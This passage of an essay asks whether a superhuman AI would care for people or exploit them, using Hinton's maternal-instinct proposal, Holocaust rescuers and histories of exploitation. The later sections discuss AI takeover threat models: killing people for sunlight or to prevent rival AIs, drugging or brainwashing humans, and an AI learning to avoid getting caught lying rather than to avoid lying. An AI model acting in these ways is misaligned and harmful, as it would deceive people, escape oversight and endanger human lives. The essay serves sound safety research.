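At a Las Vegas conference in August 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, proposed building something like "maternal instincts" into AI (Egan, *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*). Hinton expects any capable AI to seek survival and control, because both help it achieve almost any other goal, and he thinks people will fail to keep a smarter AI submissive. He said the only known example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby". He admitted that he didn't know how to build such instincts into a machine.

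In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), Hinton said that a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, that her hormones reward her for being kind to it, and that she genuinely cares about it. An AI able to rewrite its own code could remove such feelings, but Hinton argued that it wouldn't want to, just as most mothers would refuse to switch off their instincts because they know their babies would suffer.

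That argument is reasonable for an AI that already cares, but it doesn't show that the care would be as unconditional as Hinton says. Hrdy's research suggests that mothers' commitment varies with their circumstances, and that some mothers give up a child before they have become attached. An AGI might have enough resources to avoid the pressures that poor mothers face, but it might still abandon people if it never became attached to them.

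Other researchers objected to the relationship itself. Fei-Fei Li, who helped pioneer image recognition, told CNN that Hinton had framed the problem wrongly and that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI, preferred collaboration between people and AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed hard-wired rules such as empathy and subservience to humans, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. A critique in TechCentral.ie (2026) objected to the proposal's assumptions about gender. The evidence that fathers and grandmothers also have nurturing instincts supports that objection.

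A caring AI could also care too much. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses the writer Brian Christian's worry that powerful AI might spoil people and leave them passive. Good carers instead help children learn to care for others and live their own lives. The superintendents who kept capable residents for life believed they were being kind, so an AI would need to want people's independence as well as their comfort. A presidential column published by the Association for Psychological Science reverses Hinton's picture and treats people as the carers, since parents have always had to raise independent beings who may reject their values.

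In November 2025 an interviewer asked Hinton whether work on his proposal had begun, and he answered "Not really". Balogh (2026) has since tried it in a tiny simulated world, described in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*. A "mother" network teaches a "child" network to care about people who need water, then leaves. The child also earns rewards for a task of its own. Each action gets a score from 0 for poisoning someone to 1 for no harm. In one situation a person needs a drink within two steps, and the only water is poisoned.

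| Action | Score for immediate harm | Score including later harm |
|---|---|---|
| Give the poisoned water | 0 | 0 |
| Do a faster version of its own task | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Do its own task for one step | 1 | 0.2 |
| Replace the water | 1 | 1 |

If the child spends one step on its own task, it harms nobody immediately but leaves too little time to replace and deliver the water. The child may choose only actions with a score of at least 0.5, if there are any, so it has to replace the water. Balogh shows that this veto works however much the child wants to do something else. Multiplying each reward by its score would not be enough, because a harmful action with a reward of 100 and a score of 0.2 would come to 20 and beat a harmless one with a reward of 3.

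The trained networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. But the guarantee depends on a fixed list of harms and a small set of situations that Balogh defined in advance, and he didn't test a child more capable than its mother. Hinton's argument also depends on the child choosing to keep the veto, and Balogh has no general result on whether it would.

### Cues or similarity

Hinton's and Byrnes's plans both need an AI to direct its care at humans. Byrnes thinks this may be fairly easy. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he looks for the innate reactions behind human social feelings. The brainstem's face detector, for example, seems to respond mostly to three dark blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth. If human care starts from cues like this, programmers could choose different ones for an AGI. Byrnes thinks it would be straightforward to make an AGI find cockroaches adorable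 and kittens disgusting.

A rival view is that people care about others in proportion to how similar those others seem to them. People tend to feel more for apes than for other mammals, less still for octopuses and almost nothing for microbes. Aurélien Miralles and colleagues (2019) found some support for this pattern. They showed about 3,500 people pairs of photographs of living things and asked which they empathized with more, or would save first. On the whole, participants favored species more closely related to humans. An AGI with the same instinct might be kind mainly to other AGIs.

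Closely related species also tend to have faces and expressions that people can read, so this result fits Byrnes's theory as well. The treatment of particular animals fits Byrnes's theory better than it fits an explanation based on ancestry. Dogs and pigs are equally distant relatives of humans, and rats are closer relatives than either, yet people eat pigs, poison rats and spend billions on dogs. Similarity of appearance might explain more than ancestry does, but pugs don't look much like adult humans.

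The evidence favors cues as the starting point for care, but it doesn't show that engineers could easily choose the right ones. Byrnes has several doubts. An AGI might need a great many live conversations with people to develop adult social feelings, which would be slow and expensive. Compassion might also be hard to separate from envy and other unwanted emotions. The cues would have to be accurate, because the AGI might care for teddy bears or microbes to people's detriment if they were too broad, and might overlook some people if they were too narrow.

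## People who rescued Jews during the Holocaust

People who hid Jews in German-occupied Europe could lose their property, freedom or lives, often for strangers who had nothing to give them. Parents and pet owners seldom risk their lives to care for a child or pet, and most of their neighbors approve. Hosts also held great power over the people they hid, because a host who tired of the danger could go to the police and sometimes collect a reward. In 1943 a group of Dutch bounty hunters earned 7.50 guilders for each Jew they found, and they turned in more than 8,000.

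### How many people helped

Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, awards the title Righteous Among the Nations to non-Jews who rescued Jews. It had honored 28,707 people from 51 countries by January 2024, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Righteous Among the Nations*. In July 2026, a member of the committee that awards the title put the total at more than 29,000 (Polskie Radio, *Family of Polish couple who hid Jewish neighbor from Nazis*, 2026). Yad Vashem is still adding names. *Mother and daughter honoured as Righteous Among the Nations in Germany* (Rosenberg, 2026) describes a Berlin ceremony on 30 November for two women who had protected Jewish children.

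Yad Vashem's *FAQs* list four conditions for the title Righteous Among the Nations. The rescuer must have actively tried to save a Jew from death or deportation, and must have risked life, liberty or position. The motive must have been to help, which excludes people who acted for payment, to convert someone or to adopt a child. Testimony from the person helped, or clear documents, must confirm the rescue. Yad Vashem also refuses the title to some people who saved Jews but harmed others.

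The count is well below the true number of rescuers. Some survivors never applied on their rescuers' behalf because the memories were too painful, or because they lived in Communist countries and could not. When a rescue failed, often nobody was left to testify. Yad Vashem's *Names and Numbers of Righteous Among the Nations* (2022) gives the example of Berlin, where 5,000 to 7,000 Jews went into hiding and only about a quarter survived. Many of the Germans who helped those who died remain unknown.

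The *Fact Sheet on Holocaust Rescue* estimates that between 500,000 and a million people across Europe helped Jews, including 160,000 to 300,000 Poles. It says the Polish helpers were 1 to 2.5% of the population, which seems too high. Poland had about 24 million ethnic Poles before the war, so the share would be 0.7 to 1.3%. The historian Peter Hayes, quoted by Facing History and Ourselves, estimates that at most 5 to 10% of the European Jews who survived did so because non-Jews hid and supported them.

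### What rescuers risked

Penalties for helping Jews ranged from fines or the loss of a job to prison, concentration camp and death, according to Sprawiedliwi's *The title of Righteous Among the Nations*. They were harshest in Poland, Ukraine, Belarus and Serbia. From October 1941, German law in occupied Poland imposed the death penalty on anyone who knowingly sheltered a Jew outside a ghetto. In March 1944, German police in the village of Markowa shot Józef and Wiktoria Ulma, their six small children and the eight Jews they were hiding. Polish researchers have found that the Germans executed several hundred people for helping Jews, and have identified 341 of them.

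According to Yad Vashem's *A Look at Various Countries in the Context of Rescue*, people who helped Jews in Austria risked being sent to a concentration camp or, from 1941, to fight on the Russian front. Danes caught helping Jews were mostly treated leniently.

Poland has the most recognised rescuers, 7,318, but it also had by far the most Jews. That comes to about 2 recognised rescuers for every 1,000 Jews who lived there before the war, compared with about 44 in the Netherlands. One would expect this difference if the death penalty for helping Jews in Poland deterred people, but Dutch survivors also found it much easier to apply to Yad Vashem to have their rescuers recognised.

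### The Oliners' study

Samuel Oliner was 12 when the Germans murdered his family in Poland, and a Catholic woman helped him pass as a Christian farm boy. He became a sociologist in the United States, and in *The Altruistic Personality* (1988) he and Pearl Oliner tried to find out how people like her differed from others. Their team interviewed 406 rescuers, 126 people from the same countries who had not been recognised as rescuers, and 150 survivors. They asked about family, religion, politics and wartime life, and used standard questionnaires on empathy, self-esteem, social responsibility and sense of control over events.

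Rescuers and non-rescuers had similar self-esteem, and both groups knew the Germans were persecuting Jews. But rescuers scored higher on social responsibility and were more affected by other people's pain. They more often remembered parents who reasoned with them instead of hitting them, and who taught them that moral duties apply to everyone. The Oliners called the main difference "extensivity", a tendency to form committed relationships and feel responsible for many kinds of people. In the terms used for the other cases, rescuers had wider moral circles.

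The Oliners also sorted rescuers by what had prompted their first act of help.

| What prompted the first act | Share of rescuers |
|---|---|
| A sense of what their church, family or other group expected | 52% |
| Empathy with a person in distress | 37% |
| A principle of their own, such as justice | 11% |

If rescuers described their motives accurately, loyalty to a group with the right norms led to more rescues than direct sympathy did. Byrnes's Approval Reward might produce that loyalty.

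This explanation is harder to apply to rescuers who kept their actions secret. Bolesław and Władysława Pogorzelski, a Polish couple with eight children, hid Szmul Garber after he fled the Białystok ghetto in 1942. Armed men once tried to make Bolesław give him up. Their granddaughter says the couple never talked about what they had done. Yad Vashem learned of it through Garber's son. They could hardly have done it for their neighbors' praise. Byrnes could reply that they imagined the approval of someone they admired, but this makes the theory hard to test against such cases. Einolf (2010), who studied the Oliners' theory, suspects that an emotional reward can explain small favors but not risking one's life.

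### Problems with the evidence

The Oliners interviewed people about 40 years after the war. By then rescuers knew the outcome of what they had done, and most had received a medal for rescuing Jews. They may have remembered their childhoods as kinder than they were because that fitted the people they had become. Helping someone for two years could also have made them more empathetic, in which case the questionnaires measured an effect of rescuing as well as a cause.

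The sample also tilts the findings toward altruism, because the team found most of its rescuers through Yad Vashem, which rejects people who helped for money. The historian Jan Grabowski has described Poles who hid Jews for payment and threw them out or betrayed them when the money ran out.

The comparison group is also flawed. The Oliners matched non-rescuers to rescuers on age, sex, education and where they had lived, but couldn't match them on opportunity. A non-rescuer may have had no spare room and no Jewish acquaintances, and may never have had to decide whether to help. Of the 126 non-rescuers, 53 said they had helped Jews or joined the resistance, but nobody had verified this. If many of them were telling the truth, the real difference between people who helped and people who did nothing was larger than the study found.

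Midlarsky, Fagin Jones and Corley (2005), in *Personality Correlates of Heroic Rescue During the Holocaust*, compared 80 verified rescuers with 73 bystanders and 43 people who had emigrated from Europe before the war. Using scores for traits such as empathy, risk-taking and social responsibility, they sorted 80.2% of the participants into the correct group. Guessing "rescuer" for everyone would have been right 41% of the time. This is a strong result, but classification rules usually do worse on people they weren't fitted to, and the researchers measured personality six decades after the events.

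### The effect of being asked

Varese and Yaish (2000), in *The Importance of Being Asked*, reanalyzed the Oliners' data to study the role of opportunity in rescue. About two-thirds of rescuers first helped because someone asked them to, either the person in danger or a go-between. Of everyone in the data who was asked, 96% helped.

This figure depends on how the Oliners chose their sample, so it doesn't show that almost anyone would have hidden a Jew if asked. They interviewed about three rescuers for every non-rescuer, but in occupied Europe non-rescuers vastly outnumbered rescuers. The table applies the same answers to an imaginary town of 100,000 people in which 1% were rescuers. It assumes that the 96% describes the Oliners' full sample, which would mean that about 11 non-rescuers had been asked to help.

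| | Oliners' sample | Imaginary town |
|---|---|---|
| Rescuers | 406 | 1,000 |
| Rescuers who were asked | 272 (67%) | 670 |
| Non-rescuers | 126 | 99,000 |
| Non-rescuers who were asked | 11 (9%) | About 8,600 |
| Share of those asked who helped | 96% | About 7% |

In the imaginary town, about 93% of the people who were asked refused. Even so, being asked made people roughly twenty times as likely to become rescuers, since only about 0.4% of those whom nobody asked did.

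Some of this gap must come from character, because Jews in danger did not ask people at random. A request to the wrong person could be fatal for both sides. Varese and Yaish's earlier working paper, *Altruism*, found that rescuers dealt with this risk by helping people they already knew or people sent by a trusted intermediary. Intermediaries presumably also went to those they expected to say yes. Non-rescuers who had turned someone away also had good reason to forget it, or not to mention it to an interviewer.

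Still, a request could matter even to people of good character, because many who would have helped did not know how to begin or whom to trust. It is also much harder to avoid thinking about the victims, the first failure of sympathy that Byrnes lists, when a person is standing at the door.

### Denmark and other countries

In 1961, the historian Raul Hilberg listed the number of Jewish victims from each occupied country. According to an essay from the educational organisation Humanity in Action, the huge differences between countries became clear only when historians turned his totals into percentages. The figures below are approximate, except for the number of recognised rescuers, which comes from Echoes & Reflections' *Yad Vashem Criteria for "Righteous Among the Nations"* (2026).

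| Country | Jewish population | Share killed | Recognised rescuers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 7,800 | Under 2% | 22 |
| Bulgaria, pre-war borders | 50,000 | Almost none | 20 |
| France | 320,000 | 25% | 4,303 |
| Belgium | 65,000 | 40% | 1,819 |
| Netherlands | 140,000 | 75% | 6,137 |
| Poland | 3.3 million | 90% | 7,318 |

The two countries where nearly all Jews survived have the fewest recognized rescuers. In Denmark this is partly because the resistance asked Yad Vashem to honor it as a group. But in both countries, most Jews survived without spending years hiding in other people's homes.

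In late September 1943 Georg Duckwitz, a German diplomat in Copenhagen, warned Danish politicians that the Germans were about to arrest the country's Jews. The politicians told Jewish leaders, and most Jews had left home by the time the police came on the night of 1 October. Over the next few weeks, Danish fishermen took about 7,200 Jews across the strait to Sweden. Many charged for the trip, often about 1,000 kroner a person, and other Danes raised money for those who couldn't pay.

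Many Danes behaved admirably, but they had unusual advantages. Sweden was neutral, willing to take everyone and only about four kilometres away at the nearest point. Denmark had few Jews to move, they had lived freely until the week of the rescue, and German forces made little effort to stop the boats. Norway also borders Sweden, but its police had begun arresting Jews a year earlier, and Germany deported and killed more than a third of Norway's Jews. In Lithuania, German units and local collaborators shot most of the country's Jews within six months of the invasion, so potential rescuers had almost no time.

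Bulgaria was Germany's ally, and its government agreed in 1943 to deport Jews. Members of parliament and Orthodox bishops protested, and the king backed down on deporting Jews from within Bulgaria's pre-war borders. But Bulgarian officials had already handed over more than 11,000 Jews from the Greek and Yugoslav land that Bulgaria occupied, and nearly all of them died. The protesters saved about 50,000 people, far more than most networks of hiding places could.

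### Religious minorities in the Low Countries

Countries differed in too many ways for comparisons between them to isolate the effect of local people. The political scientist Robert Braun avoided much of this problem by comparing places within the Netherlands and Belgium. In a 2016 article he traced what happened to 93% of Dutch Jews and mapped how far they had lived from different churches. Jews were more likely to escape deportation if they lived near a minority church, meaning a Catholic church in a mainly Protestant area or a Protestant church in a mainly Catholic one.

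In the Dutch textile town of Almelo, where Catholics were a minority, two Catholic chaplains found hiding places for Jews, and many escaped. Far fewer escaped in a similar town nearby with a Catholic majority.

Braun suggests that members of a minority had more reason to identify with another threatened group. Their churches were also close-knit and somewhat isolated from their neighbors, which made it easier to hide people from informers. More tolerant towns might have attracted both minorities and helpful neighbors, so Braun compared Jews within the same municipality, and the pattern remained. Catholics helped more in one place and Protestants in another, so neither church's teaching can explain the results.

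The same explanation fits Le Chambon-sur-Lignon, a mostly Protestant village in Catholic France whose people had grown up with stories of their ancestors' persecution. They and their neighbors sheltered several thousand refugees, many of them Jews. When an official demanded a list of the Jews there, the village's pastor, André Trocmé, refused, replying, "We know only human beings," according to Yad Vashem's *The Righteous Among the Nations*. But having been a victim doesn't always have this effect, as the Māori conquest of the Moriori shows.

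### Character or opportunity

Opportunity and character partly explain different things. In *The Rescuer Self*, Fogelman uses the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley's model of helping in an emergency, in which a bystander must notice the problem, see it as an emergency, take responsibility, choose how to help and then do it. Opportunity affects whether people get as far as choosing how to help. Fogelman treats taking responsibility as the crucial step, and character, including the belief that one's actions can make a difference, probably matters most there.

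Opportunity explains the large differences between countries better than character does. The gap between Denmark and the Netherlands, for example, is probably too large to be explained by Danes being kinder. Character is more useful for explaining why one family took in a stranger when their neighbors, living under the same law, did not. Even there, Braun's results suggest that a person's church could matter as much as their temperament.

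The contrast between rescuers and bystanders poses a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to model an AGI on human motives. The rescuers had ordinary human instincts, so those instincts can lead someone to risk death for a powerless stranger. But the far more numerous people who did nothing had the same instincts, and an engineer who copied a typical European of 1942 would most likely build a bystander. Copying a rescuer would require knowing which traits mattered, and the best studies leave that uncertain. It might also require reproducing the rescuer's circumstances, such as their church and a trusted friend who asked them to help.

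The rescuers also had little power. In July 1942, Dutch Catholic bishops had a protest against the deportations read out in churches. A week later, the Germans arrested Catholics of Jewish descent, including the philosopher Edith Stein, and sent most of them to Auschwitz. Individuals could hide a few people from the German state, but only Allied armies could stop it. If an AGI became as powerful as that state, a few kind but weaker systems might save some people, but they would not stop the AGI.

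## What the cases share, and whether an AGI would have a motive to exploit people

A Georgia planter and a Polish couple hiding a Jewish neighbor both had nearly complete power over other people, and they used it in opposite ways. The table compares ten cases on the five questions to help find what made the difference. Pets have their own row. The table leaves out the psychology experiments because nobody in them held lasting power over anyone.

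| Case | Power gap | What the strong gained | Could the weak retaliate or bargain? | How the strong saw the weak | What limited the harm, and the cost to the strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory farming | Near total | Cheap meat, eggs and milk | No | Able to suffer, but unimportant or out of mind | Animals have to survive and grow; almost no cost |
| Animal welfare laws | Near total | The same | No | Owed freedom from needless suffering | Voters and courts; somewhat higher prices |
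| Atlantic slavery | Very large | Labor, and nearly half of Southern wealth | A little, through flight and revolt | Useful, and supposedly content | Resale value, then defeat in war |
| British abolition | Very large | Sugar and trade | Somewhat, through revolt | Human, but not equal | Voters and campaigners; perhaps 1.8% of national income a year |
| Colonial conquest | Usually large | Land, labor, silver | Some peoples could | Inferior, or in the way | Armed resistance, trade, rival empires; little given up willingly |
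| Prisoners of war | Total over the captive, often small between armies | Saved food, forced labor | Through their own army | Enemies | Fear of reprisal, hope of exchange; a modest cost |
| Institutions and sterilization | Near total | Cheaper care, unpaid labor | Barely, until families could sue | Burdens, threats, or better off managed | Exposure, lawsuits, self-advocacy; costlier care |
| Infants and disabled relatives | Near total | Mostly company and affection | No | Loved individuals | Attachment; years of unpaid work |
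| Pets | Near total | Company | No | Members of the household | Affection; billions of dollars a year |
| Hiding Jews | Near total over those in hiding | Usually nothing | No | People in danger | Conviction, group norms, being asked; risk of death |

Ten hand-picked cases can't support statistics, but they can rule some explanations out.

### What separates exploitation from care

The size of the power gap explains little about how the strong treat the weak. A baby is as helpless as a piglet, yet people usually care for babies and raise piglets for slaughter. A wide gap lets the strong do as they like, so the outcome depends on what they want.

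The ability to retaliate matters more, but mostly when the strong don't care about the weak. The threat of reprisals protected many prisoners of war, and cavalry protected the Mapuche for two centuries. Infants can't retaliate, but they usually don't need to because adults care about them.

Recognising that victims had minds wasn't enough to protect them either. Buyers paid extra for enslaved blacksmiths because of their skill, Spanish officials exploited Andean people while accepting that they could reason, and pork eaters who learned that pigs are clever gave them little more moral weight.

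The most useful factor in explaining these cases is whether the strong could get what they wanted without harming the weak. People can't get bacon without killing pigs, plantation profits depended on workers who could not leave, and sheep farmers in Tasmania wanted the grasslands where Aboriginal people hunted. But a parent or a dog owner mostly wants the child or the dog alive and nearby. The same species can move from one group to the other, as dogs have in South Korea, where fewer are now eaten and more are kept as pets.

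It also matters whether the people making the decision profit from the exploitation. Most British MPs had no money in sugar, and Californian voters could ban the sale of pork from crated sows without owning any sows. Virginia's legislature, which included many slaveowners, kept slavery in 1832.

Self-interest doesn't explain several of the cases. In 1942 a labor shortage led Germany to keep more Soviet prisoners alive, but it went on murdering Jews, so hatred and ideology outweighed material gain. Sweden sterilized thousands of people while it was growing rich. Other people were treated better than self-interest required. Robert Carter freed about 500 people at great expense, and the American army treated its Iraqi prisoners decently in 1991 when it had little to fear from reprisals. Affection can also do harm by itself, as it has to pugs.

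### The argument from material need

If people exploit others mainly for what they get out of it, an AGI might leave humanity alone once it had better ways to get everything it wanted. An AGI with good robots would have no use for plantation slaves, Potosí miners or the unpaid residents who kept American institutions running.

Paul Christiano made a careful version of this argument in an online exchange with Nate Soares. Christiano thinks humans care a little about what weak creatures want, and kill cows only because doing so meaningfully helps them get something else. He expects humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on the preferences of whatever weak agents happen to exist, although cows get only a small part of that. Since humans are the only smart minds anyone has observed, he finds it strange to be confident that an AI would be a million times less kind than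 they are.

One objection is that humans are treating one of their own quirks, kindness, as typical. Christiano agrees that it would be a mistake to expect AIs to like art because humans do. But any species about to build a powerful AI, kind or not, would wonder whether the AI will be kind, so humans did not choose the question because they happen to be kind.

He is not optimistic about an AI takeover, and puts the chance that one would kill billions of people at around 50%. Much of the danger he sees comes from war and rapid industrial growth, which could kill people even if the AI had some concern for them.

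A weakness of the argument is that a little kindness from the powerful protects weaker beings only if the powerful want nothing that conflicts with it. People may well spend more than a millionth of their resources on animals' interests, but they spend far more on eating animals such as cows.

### Trading with ants

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues in *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023) that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. She is responding to people who doubt that an AI would bargain with humans, and who often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Ants could do a lot of useful work. A colony of a million eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, and Grace guesses that it would clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day in sugar. People can't force ants to do this work, so they would benefit from a deal, but they can't tell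 the ants what they want or promise to pay them. Even "go over there and we won't kill you" would be a valuable message if ants could understand it.

An AGI could talk to people, so in this respect humans would be much better placed than ants. Grace concedes that AI may eventually do everything people can do, whereas humans still can't match ants at squeezing into pipes. But she doesn't think AI has to reach that point as soon as it becomes powerful.

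Human history is less encouraging about whether communication protects the weaker party. People can communicate with dogs and horses well enough to get a lot of work out of them, but owners feed and breed them to suit themselves. Slaveowners could talk to the people they enslaved and still exploited them. Trade protected the Cree only until Canada wanted their land.

### Sunlight

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI indifferent to people would kill them even if it needed nothing they make. It could burn plants and animals for energy, or surround the sun with solar collectors and leave the Earth to freeze. It might also kill people to stop them from building a rival AI. Soares notes that the number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car, and that the remaining ones survive because some people like them. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the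 AI safety group Redwood Research, likewise predicts that industrial expansion would kill people by default, perhaps by boiling the oceans, unless the AIs' wish to spare people outweighs what the AIs would lose by doing so.

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of Soares's institute, estimates that a superintelligence collecting the sun's light would give up about one part in 2.2 billion of it by leaving a gap for Earth. He compares this to the French billionaire Bernard Arnault giving someone $77 out of $170 billion, which Arnault doesn't do just because someone asks.

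The comparison is weaker than it looks. Giving $77 to everyone on Earth would cost more than $600 billion, so Arnault has to refuse most people however generous he is. The AI would have only one Earth to spare, but it might have many other uses for sunlight, and people would have to compete with those.

A simple calculation helps show what the disagreement depends on. The weight an AI gives people is the largest share of its resources it would give up so that they could go on living on Earth as they choose. It spares them if doing so would take a smaller share than that. The figure for sunlight is Yudkowsky's, and the other numbers are invented for illustration.

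| The AI | Weight on people | Cost of sparing them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly kind and secure in its power | 1 in a million | 1 in 2.2 billion | Spares them, since the weight is about 2,200 times the cost |
| Almost indifferent | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 2.2 billion | Takes the sunlight, since the weight covers about 0.2% of the cost |
| Slightly kind, but nearly satisfied with stored copies of people | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 2.2 billion | Takes the sunlight, since the weight covers about 22% of the cost |
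| Slightly kind and still fighting for control | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | Sacrifices them, since the cost is 1,000 times the weight |

The third AI starts with the same weight as the first, one in a million. But it gets 99.99% of what it cares about from digital copies of people's brains, which take almost no resources to keep, so only a ten-thousandth of that weight is left as a reason to spend resources on living people.

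The fourth row matters because an AI would only have to give up sunlight late, when it was already rich. Christiano thinks that killing most people might be the easiest way for a fairly weak AI to win a conflict, whereas a very powerful one could protect itself from humanity with less than a trillionth of its resources. If so, people would be in most danger while the AI was still insecure. Colonial governors behaved similarly, abandoning policies of protection when settlers felt threatened.

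### What counts as kindness

Soares also doubts that an AI that put a small weight on "human interests" would act as people hope. He coins the word "pseudokindness" for caring about the preferences of weak agents, and says it could take many forms. An AI might grant every wish, which would leave only the most careful people alive and well. It might have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences includes letting the baby grow up. Soares suspects that humans who met a young alien species would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of giving it what it wanted. He says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures he valued more.

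Christiano replies that this makes kindness sound much harder than it is. When ordinary people try to help someone and find that the person hates the help, they try something else. An AI would not need a perfect theory of human welfare to notice that people don't want to die, and it could also leave them alone.

The conduct of superintendents at American institutions gives each of them some support. The superintendents meant well and still sterilized people who objected, but most did not kill their patients. By the end of the exchange, Soares was somewhat closer to thinking that an AI with the wrong goals might keep people alive and warp them to suit itself.

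### Wants that wealth doesn't satisfy

Factory farming persists in rich countries, which counts against the idea that abundance ends exploitation. This is consistent with Christiano's claim that people harm cows only for real gains, but the gain can be as small as a pleasant dinner. Conquest for land is a closer parallel to an AGI that doesn't need workers. British colonists in Tasmania had little need for Aboriginal labor, but they still took the land. The equivalent for an AGI would be sunlight, metal and places to put its machines.

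A humanlike AGI might also want something from people that robots couldn't supply. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes suggests that a powerful AI that wants human admiration could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could adore it more. An AI with Sympathy Reward alone might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, because it would count their pleasure and ignore their objections. An indifferent AI would have neither motive. Byrnes hopes that the pride and respect for norms that come from Approval Reward would keep an AI from drugging people. But Approval Reward also produces the wish for admiration, so engineers would have to get the balance right.

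### How an AGI would differ from people

Evolution gave people social instincts, but Byrnes argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) that a brain-like AGI would lack them unless programmers put them in. Such a system would choose its actions by searching for whatever brings about the future it wants. That search tends to turn a harmless goal into a dangerous one. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a reason to drug the human, and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". So the human record suggests what might happen if engineers gave an AGI humanlike social instincts, which nobody yet knows how to do.

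If they succeeded, they would also choose which beings the AGI responded to. Human instincts react to charismatic animals as well as to people, but Byrnes leans toward tuning an AGI to care about people specifically. Animals could then be treated well to the extent that people want it, and he says they mostly do "when it's costless". When treating animals well costs more, the result has been factory farming.

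Designers could also choose whose approval the AGI seeks, whereas parents, as Byrnes points out, can't control whom their teenagers admire. A slave-owning planter designing an AGI in 1850 would have made it admire other planters, so this control is an advantage over the human case only if the designers choose well.

Past reform came largely through pressure from people the powerful could not ignore. Dissenters could vote out MPs, enslaved Jamaicans rebelled, and the parents of Willowbrook's residents went to court. A single dominant AGI might have no voters or equals to answer to, and people would be too weak to frighten it. The prisoner-of-war game predicts abuse when only one side holds prisoners, unless that side has some other reason for restraint.

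Having no equals could make an AGI treat people better in one way. A shopper can excuse buying ordinary bacon because one purchase changes almost nothing, but an AGI that controlled everything would not have that excuse, since whatever it decided would happen. If there were many AGIs instead, competition might favor those that used no resources on people. Christiano thinks the pressure against tiny amounts of kindness would be trivial, but a bigger sacrifice would be harder to sustain.

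Training could also remove the kind of kindness that evolution happened to leave in people. Christiano finds one argument of this sort compelling: evolution shaped people while they were not very clever, but engineers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. Kindness would eventually disappear if it often lowered the AI's score in training, though it might last if it never did.

An AGI's concerns could later change as it reflects on them. Bollard describes the optimists' hope that rational AIs would persuade people to extend to all animals what they already believe about some, and the pessimists' fear that AI would make today's attitudes permanent. He doubts that AI will lock in anything while humans remain in control. An AGI's own concern might also narrow if it asked why it should favor the people who happen to exist over better ones it could create, and found no answer it liked.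 Similarly, when people learned of the identifiable-victim effect, the tendency to give more to an identified victim than to anonymous ones, they became more consistent mainly by giving less.

### Virtue without the risk of getting caught

Most people behave decently partly because others might find out if they didn't. In *Notes on technical alignment*, Byrnes has a pessimist and an optimist debate whether Approval Reward could keep an AGI honest and helpful once it had nothing to fear.

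The pessimist thinks the reward can produce cooperation only in groups whose members have similar power and can shame one another. People with unchecked power over others often behave badly. Byrnes, who describes himself as unusually scrupulous about honesty, says that when he is tempted to lie he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. An AGI could make plans in which getting caught was inconceivable, so this deterrent would stop working.

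The optimist answers that people also care how they would look to someone who can't reward them, such as Jesus or a cartoon character, and nobody can manipulate a cartoon character into approving. Byrnes also notices that he dreads being caught in a lie even by people who wouldn't mind, but is willing to annoy people by disagreeing when he is confident he's right. He concludes that pride in being honest and correct motivates him more than fear of blame. The optimist also cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about 30 years and, in this telling, stayed sane and humble. Lee is a mixed example because he also jailed opponents without trial, and the optimist admits that his power was not absolute.

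The case of the Pogorzelski couple, who hid a man and never spoke of it afterwards, supports the optimist, while that of the guards at Abu Ghraib, who abused prisoners until photographs came out, supports the pessimist. Byrnes concludes that some virtue can survive an extreme power gap, "but it's not automatic".

Byrnes thinks it depends on where the pride comes from. An AGI that learned its virtues by winning a particular person's approval would probably learn to seem honest, because every successful lesson would have ended in approval but only some in honesty. He prefers to start from something the AGI enjoys for its own sake. If it disliked confusion and delighted in understanding, it might come to admire others who explain things clearly and truthfully, and then take pride in doing the same. He believes his own honesty developed this way, though this is one person's account of himself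 and he remains unsure of the mechanism.

Seth Herd, another AGI safety researcher, is more doubtful about the whole approach. He expects that an AGI probably won't have human social instincts, because they are hard to reverse-engineer. He also thinks they wouldn't be enough, because people behave well only in a particular social setting that an AGI would not share. In his account of slavery and genocide, some of the instigators are psychopaths, and many ordinary people then talk themselves into false beliefs that protect their self-image and keep the peace with their neighbors. Others see the truth but go along because their families would suffer if they didn't.

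If Herd is right about the neighbors, an AGI without peers would lack one cause of atrocity and one source of reform. It would have no family to protect or crowd to please. It would also lack one motive for rescue, since group expectations prompted about half of the Oliners' rescuers to act.

### Language models and animals

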